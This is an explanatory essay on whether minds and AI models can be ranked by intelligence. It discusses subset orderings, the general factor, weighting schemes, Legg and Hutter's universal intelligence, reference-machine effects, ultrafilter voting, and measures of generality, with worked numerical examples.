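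If "learn" covers every computable sequence, then no mind can therefore learn everything that other minds can. These results don't rule out a mind with the abilities of every person and animal that has ever lived, which is a much weaker requirement. Limiting minds' size and running time can also make a top rank possible. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes an agent that ranks at least as high as any program within a given length and running time, if a short enough proof shows that the program does not overstate its expected reward. The agent chooses among those programs, so it needs much more computing time than any one of them.

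### Making the comparison usable

The easiest way to exclude passwords is to agree on a list of tasks in advance. The ranking then applies only to that list, and whoever writes the list can decide the result, as with the animal test batteries. But such a limited ranking is often enough. For example, a hospital can choose between two diagnostic systems without comparing them on unrelated tasks such as chess.

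Another option is to ignore small exceptions and say that one mind ranks at least as high as another if it can do at least 99% of the tasks the other can. A single password would then not matter on a list of a thousand tasks, but the ordering could be inconsistent. If A can do 99 of B's 100 tasks, and B can do 99 of C's 100, A may be able to do only 98 of C's. Then A would rank at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, but A would not rank at least as high as C.

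Comparing scores ability by ability avoids having to choose a pass mark. One mind ranks above another if it scores higher on every ability. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) applies this rule to language models, using people's choices between pairs of anonymous answers to estimate how good each model is at coding, mathematics and following instructions. It eliminates a model only if another model is better at all three. Three models remained, so even with only three abilities, no model ranked above all the others.

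Some groups of minds are easier to rank. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for several AI systems and found that their profiles had much the same shape but different overall levels. If two profiles have exactly the same shape, the system with the higher level is stronger in every ability. In most of the systems, language, general knowledge and social understanding were among the strongest abilities, while planning and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when they are out of sight) were among the weakest. People would be harder to fit into this ranking, since babies understand object permanence before they can speak.

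Measurement error can make two minds look incomparable when they are not. Suppose one mind is better than another at ten abilities, and the test for each ability has a 95% chance of showing this. If the errors are independent, all ten tests will show it only about 60% of the time. So if a mind that does better on most tests scores slightly lower on one or two, that is weak evidence that the two minds differ in kind.

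We could also use a rule that ranks every pair, either by weighting the tasks or by having environments vote on which of two agents is more intelligent, as in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019).

### What a common factor changes

The general factor, g, affects how often one person ranks above another on every ability. The figures below illustrate this with assumed correlations, not results from a study.

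Suppose we measure ten abilities precisely enough to avoid ties, and choose two people at random. If the abilities are independent, the first person has a 1 in 2 chance of being better at each one, so the chance of being better at all ten is 1 in 1,024. The second person has the same chance, so the chance that one of them is better at all ten is 1 in 512, or about 0.2%.

Now suppose that the scores are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted total of them) and that every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5, which is about typical for humans. The differences between the two people on the ten abilities then also correlate at 0.5. We can generate such differences by drawing eleven independent numbers from the same bell curve and subtracting the eleventh from each of the other ten. The differences correlate because they all involve the eleventh number.

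All ten differences are positive only if the eleventh number is the smallest, which has a probability of 1/11. They are all negative only if it is the largest, which has the same probability. So one person beats the other on everything in 2/11 of cases, or about 18%. With k abilities, the share is 2/(k + 1), compared with 2/2ᵏ if the abilities are independent:

| Number of abilities | Independent | Correlated at 0.5 |
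|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 10% |

When two people are compared on ten abilities, a strong common factor makes it about 93 times as likely that one of them is better at all ten. Even so, in 82% of pairs each person is better than the other at something. The abilities would have to correlate at about 0.83 for one person to be better at all ten in half of all pairs. At 0.73, the average correlation that Ilić and Gignac found among language models' test scores, this would be true of about 38% of pairs.

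Many of these differences would be too small to matter in practice. If we ignore differences of up to half a standard deviation on each ability (7.5 points on an IQ scale), the share of comparable pairs rises from 18% to about 37%. If the abilities were independent, it would rise only to about 2%.

These figures do not depend on what causes the correlations. They apply only to pairs from the same population, so we cannot use them to work out how often a person would beat a crow, or a computer program, at all ten.

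## Whether overlapping capabilities can be turned into one score

If each of two minds does better than the other on some tasks, we can rank them only by deciding how much each task counts. In the earlier example, Ana scored 90 on arithmetic and 40 on drawing, while Ben scored 60 on both. Ana ranks above Ben if arithmetic makes up more than 40% of the total, and below him if it makes up less. If one of them had scored higher on both tasks, any positive weights would have given the same order. The weights therefore matter only for pairs that the subset ordering and similar task-by-task comparisons leave unranked.

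### The argument that no weighting is privileged

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any score for general intelligence would depend on an arbitrary choice of weights. To build one, we would have to divide thinking into kinds of task, decide how much weight to give each kind, measure performance on all of them and combine the results. We might also add a penalty for being hopeless at something important. One plausible set of choices might give a system a score of 3.56, but another, about as plausible, would give a very different number.

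Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the obvious solution of giving the most weight to what people do well. They argue that this only builds in our preferences, and that a dolphin could just as unfairly judge us by tasks that suit dolphins.

Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in environments, but they think goals and environments vary in too many ways for a single number to represent them all.

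### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest asking how similar minds are to us, rather than ranking them above or below us. A familiar intelligence has roughly our pattern of strengths and weaknesses, and a strange one does not. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's. A mind can also be outwardly familiar but inwardly strange, if it acts as we do but works differently. Schwitzgebel had credited the idea to Chilson in a 2023 blog post, *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy*, where he described her view that we should discard the scale from subhuman to superhuman.

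They expect AI to remain strange, with superhuman skill at some tasks and surprising failures at others, and they conclude that we can learn little about a system as a whole from a single test. One bizarre mistake isn't a good reason to dismiss a system, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack intelligence. A high score on an IQ test isn't enough to infer broad ability either.

The failures they mention are weak evidence about current models. Their examples of image classifiers fooled by tiny changes to a picture come from research published between 2014 and 2019, and their examples of trouble with counting involve chatbots such as Llama 2, which dates from 2023. They also say that AI systems struggle with everyday visual scenes and manual dexterity, but give no test results for either. The idea of strange intelligence is hard to test because it predicts only that there will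 be some unfamiliar pattern of errors, so newer models could stop making these mistakes without refuting it.

People will probably keep some advantages over AI systems for as long as those systems work so differently from brains. If that prediction is wrong, and a system does better than people at everything, it will score higher than us under every weighting. The system could still be strange, because its strengths might be in different proportions from ours.

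We can learn a lot from one test about how a language model compares with similar models, so the warning about single tests is also too strong for some purposes. Language models' benchmark scores correlate at 0.73 on average in Ilić and Gignac's sample. If scores follow a bell curve, a model two standard deviations above average on one of those tests will be below average on another only about 2% of the time. We can learn much less from an IQ test about whether a model has the abilities of a person with the same score, because the correlations that make the test informative were found among people.

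### How often different weightings agree

Even if no weighting is uniquely correct, a score could still be useful. The blog post *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* calls the objection in its title a quibble, like rejecting talk of larger-than-human machines because "largeness" is ill-defined. A giraffe is taller than a rhinoceros but lighter, so which is larger depends on what we measure. A blue whale, however, is larger than a mouse by any measure.

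How often weightings disagree depends on how strongly the abilities correlate. Suppose again that we measure ten equally correlated abilities and choose two people or models at random, but now check whether two weightings put them in the same order. In one comparison, one weighting uses only five of the abilities and the other uses only the other five. In a second comparison, the weightings differ less, because both use all ten abilities but each gives double weight to a different five.

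| Correlation between abilities | Same order, no abilities in common | Same order, different five counted double |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 94% |
| 0.73 | 88% | 96% |

If abilities are unrelated, two weightings that have no abilities in common agree on which of two individuals ranks higher only half the time. If the correlation between abilities is 0.5, which is about typical for people, the weightings agree on four pairs out of five, and the individuals in the remaining pairs mostly have similar scores. So in a population whose abilities correlate this strongly, a scale can be useful even if no single weighting is uniquely correct.

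Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly anticipate this when they say that a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that correlations are weak. They cite Howard Gardner, who claims that people's intellectual skills correlate poorly, but human test results contradict him. Their argument is much stronger for minds of different kinds, such as a person and a language model, which don't belong to one population with known correlations.

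Some comparisons between kinds are still easy. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. For other pairs, we may only be able to give a range of rankings. Different weightings are also more likely to produce the same order than the same distance. Two scores might both put one system above another, with a small gap on one score and an enormous gap on the other, so a claim that AI has become "twice as intelligent" needs much more justification than a claim that it has improved.

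### Weighting environments by their simplicity

The best-known attempt to find weights that do not depend on human preferences is the formula in which Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, made their definition of intelligence precise:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. A chess environment, for example, could show the board after each move and give a reward for winning. V(π, μ) is the total reward π can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum, Σ, runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The result, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

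Each environment's weight depends on K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and halves with each extra bit. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. For example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives the first four numbers and continues with 58.

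Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of 3, 5 and 12 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/4,096. A specialist that earns the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing in the others scores about 0.00024. An agent that earns half the reward in the two simpler environments and nothing in the third scores about 0.078, 320 times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner that records which actions have brought reward after each observation and usually repeats the most rewarding one.

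Alexander objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on simple environments, those that take fewer than 100 bits to describe, even though almost all environments take more. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary computer text, too few to set out the rules of the road.

The formula also gives no special weight to the world we live in. AIXI, the uncomputable ideal agent, has the highest possible universal intelligence, but *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car it was driving. Google's self-driving system starts with a lot of knowledge about roads and would drive better, though it would do worse in environments unrelated to driving. Somebody choosing a driver should therefore weight the environments differently.

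Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and present the formula as a definition, not a practical test.

### How the choice of machine can reverse a ranking

The length of a program, and therefore K(μ), depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter measure length on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. Changing the machine changes every length by at most a fixed amount, because a program for one machine can run on another through a translator. Even so, a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

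Leike and Hutter show how much the choice of reference machine can distort the score. Suppose an environment has two doors, and an agent receives the maximum reward forever if it opens the left one and nothing forever if it opens the right. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, any agent that opens the left door scores above 0.999 and any agent that opens the right scores below 0.001, whatever they would do in other environments.

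Suppose AIXI, designed for the original reference machine, opens the right door. On the new machine, an agent that opens the left door and then does nothing ranks far above it. If AIXI opens the left door instead, we can swap the rewards to get the same result. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any agent a computer could run, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as we like.

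The choice of machine matters much less for predicting a sequence of digits. A bad choice adds only a limited number of mistakes, because the predictor sees the correct digit after each guess and can recover, whereas an agent that opens the wrong door cannot try again.

It is hard to state a rule that excludes such contrived machines. Giving the other environments a thousandth of their former weight adds only about ten bits to their descriptions, so the new machine needs only a short translator to run the old machine's programs. If we required short translators in both directions, we would have to choose the machine to compare with. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find a natural machine by considering how easily machines can simulate one another. It failed because the probabilities he was looking for do not exist.

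These results show that simplicity alone doesn't determine the weights. They don't show that switching between ordinary programming languages would often change which of two agents is ranked as more intelligent. As with human abilities, sensible weightings might rank most pairs the same way, even though contrived ones can produce almost any order.

### Letting environments vote

Alexander proposes comparing agents without adding up their rewards. His method treats each environment as a vote for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin. This avoids having to decide whether 10 points in one game are worth as much as 10 points in another.

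The simplest way to count the votes is by majority, but majorities can go in a circle. Suppose three agents earn these rewards:

| Environment | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Auction | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Card game | 6 | 3 | 9 |

A beats B in the maze and the card game. B beats C in the maze and the auction. C beats A in the auction and the card game. Each agent therefore loses to another on two of the three tasks, so there is no most intelligent agent.

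The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of counting votes avoids every problem of this kind. Suppose a finite number of voters each rank three or more candidates in any order they like, and we want to combine their rankings into one that never goes in a circle. We also want the combined ranking to place one candidate above another whenever every voter does, and to order any two candidates based only on how voters rank those two. According to Arrow's theorem, the only methods that meet these conditions are dictatorships, in which one particular voter's preferences always prevail.

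In Alexander's election, the candidates are three possible verdicts on a pair of agents: A is more intelligent, B is more intelligent, or they are equal. A dictator would be a single environment that settled every comparison. That would be a poor test of intelligence, because another agent can match any agent's success in one environment by copying that agent's actions and ignoring everything it observes.

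Arrow's theorem does not apply if there are infinitely many voters, and there are infinitely many possible environments. Alexander uses a method that Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann described in 1972. Instead of counting votes, it specifies which groups of environments are winning groups, meaning that an agent wins if it does better throughout such a group. The winning groups must follow four rules:

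- The empty group never wins.
- Adding environments to a winning group leaves it a winning group.
- The environments that two winning groups have in common also form a winning group.
- If we divide all the environments into two groups, one of them wins.

Mathematicians call a collection of groups that follows these rules an ultrafilter. The rule that the overlap of two winning groups must also be a winning group prevents circular rankings. If A beats B throughout one winning group and B beats C throughout another, then A beats C throughout the overlap, and therefore overall. Majority voting breaks this rule. In the table, A beats B in the maze and the card game, and B beats C in the maze and the auction, but the two groups share only the maze, which is not a majority.

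With finitely many environments, the rules always produce a dictator. We can divide the environments into two groups, keep the winning one, divide that again, and continue until one environment is left, which is a winning group by itself and so decides everything. With infinitely many environments, the dividing does not have to end at a single one, and mathematicians have proved that ultrafilters without a dictator exist.

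Mathematicians have also proved that nobody can write down an explicit recipe for choosing the winning groups without making one environment a dictator. Suppose we number the environments. Either the even-numbered ones or the odd-numbered ones must be a winning group, but the rules give no reason to prefer either. The same is true of infinitely many other divisions, and the recipe would have to settle them all consistently.

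This method still requires an arbitrary choice, as choosing weights did. If A does better in every even-numbered environment and B in every odd-numbered one, that choice decides which is more intelligent. Alexander accepts that different choices can give different rankings, and suggests that they might measure different types of intelligence.

Suppose an agent can tell from its first observation whether its environment is even-numbered or odd-numbered, and then copies A in the even ones and B in the odd ones. It does at least as well as each of them in every environment, and better than each in infinitely many. Yet Alexander proves that, under this method, a combined agent of this kind always ties with one of the agents it copies. If the even-numbered environments decide the comparison, it ties with A, even though it does better than A in all the odd-numbered ones.

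### Generality relative to a set of tasks

An average over tasks also depends on how common each task is. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes this dependence part of its definition of artificial general intelligence. An agent can qualify only relative to a set of tasks, the probability of each task, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as time and memory. It must also meet nine conditions, including succeeding on most tasks, learning from earlier ones, and accurately judging its own chances of success.

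Majumdar proves that an agent can qualify when tasks are weighted by one set of probabilities and fail when they are weighted by another. The proof uses extreme cases in which one task has all the probability, but the same thing can happen in ordinary cases. For example, if the standard is 70%, an assistant that succeeds at 90% of office tasks and 30% of repair tasks passes when four fifths of the tasks are office work, with a success rate of 78%, but fails when four fifths are repairs, with a rate of 42%.

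We could avoid choosing probabilities for the tasks by scoring each agent under the probabilities least favourable to it. Majumdar shows that, for a finite list of tasks, this is the agent's score on its worst task. Any agent that fails completely at one task would then score zero, so the measure would not distinguish a person from a pocket calculator.

Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can make an agent stop qualifying, but the proof requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition tolerates. If the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks, replacing 6% of the tasks with ones the agent can't do is enough to disqualify it. But if only 1% are replaced, an agent that used to fail 1% of the time would fail about 2% of the time and still qualify. A very small change can disqualify only an agent that was already near the limit.

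### Separating capability from generality

Two agents with the same total score can differ greatly in how many easy and hard tasks they solve. Suppose 100 tasks have difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 100, and two agents each solve 50 of them. The steady agent solves the easier half, and the scattered agent solves about half the tasks at every level of difficulty.

Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, proposed reporting two numbers for each agent. We first draw a curve that shows what share of the tasks the agent solves at each level of difficulty. Its capability is the area under that curve. Its generality depends on how close the curve comes to a single step, with success at everything up to some limit and failure beyond it:

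spread = √(capability × (2 × average difficulty of solved tasks − capability))

generality = 1 / spread

Both agents have a capability of 50. The steady agent's solved tasks have an average difficulty of 25, so the expression in brackets is 2 × 25 − 50 = 0. Its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. The scattered agent's solved tasks have an average difficulty of 50, which gives a spread of 50 and a generality of 0.02. An agent that solved only the harder half would be even less general, with a spread of about 71.

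Unlike g, capability and generality don't depend on how other agents perform, provided we can rate the difficulty of the tasks without using those agents' results. Hernández-Orallo and several colleagues later applied both measures to 496 people solving mazes and found almost no correlation (0.03) between capability and a standardised version of generality. On letter-series puzzles, two simple programs scored well on capability but were less general than most of the people tested, because they solved some hard series with one kind of pattern but missed easy ones with another.

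A perfectly general agent solves everything up to its limit, so if two agents are both perfectly general, the one with the higher limit can do everything the other can and more. One score is then enough to rank them, and it agrees with the subset ordering. The further agents are from perfect generality, the more a single score leaves out.

The result still depends on how we measure difficulty, and Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that even stretching the difficulty scale changes an agent's measured capability. If difficulties run from 1 to 100, an agent that solves everything up to 30 has a capability of 29, and one that solves only the tasks above 60 has a capability of 40. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase counts as one unit, the figures are about 1.5 and 0.2, so the order reverses. Stretching the scale never changes the order of perfectly general agents.

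A harder problem is that a task may be easy for one kind of mind and difficult for another. Suppose a person solves the 50 tasks easiest for people, a model solves the 50 easiest for models, and the two orders of difficulty are unrelated. If we use the human order, the person is perfectly general and the model's successes look scattered. Using the model's order reverses the result. Rating difficulty by the resources needed to find a solution, as Hernández-Orallo suggests, would treat both more fairly, but we would still have to decide which resources to count.

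### Replacing intelligence with generality

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that developers evaluate the generality of AI models instead of their intelligence. They think tests of intelligence usually assume that we want systems with many uses, that a fixed list of tasks can represent what matters, and that intelligence is a real property behind good performance. They would keep only the first assumption. In their comparison, models that scored higher on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, were not always the ones people preferred to use.

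This avoids the argument about whether a general ability exists, but not the choice of weights. Dhar and colleagues define generality as a model's expected performance across an environment of tasks, so somebody has to decide how common each task is. Later in the paper they also measure it by how widely a model's successes are spread over difficulty. They credit this measure to Hernández-Orallo, but their formula for spread is different: it measures how far the solved tasks lie from their own average difficulty. Here are the results for four agents on the scale from 0 to 100, where a lower spread means higher generality:

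| Tasks solved | Capability | Spread (Hernández-Orallo) | Spread (Dhar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All up to 50 | 50 | 0 | 102 |
| Half at every difficulty | 50 | 50 | 204 |
| Only those above 50 | 50 | 71 | 102 |
| All up to 80 | 80 | 0 | 207 |

The newer formula gives the same score to an agent that solves only the easier half and one that solves only the harder half. It also gives a slightly lower generality score to the agent that solves everything up to 80 than to the one that solves a scattered half. By this measure, an agent could become less general by learning to solve harder tasks, even if it forgot nothing.
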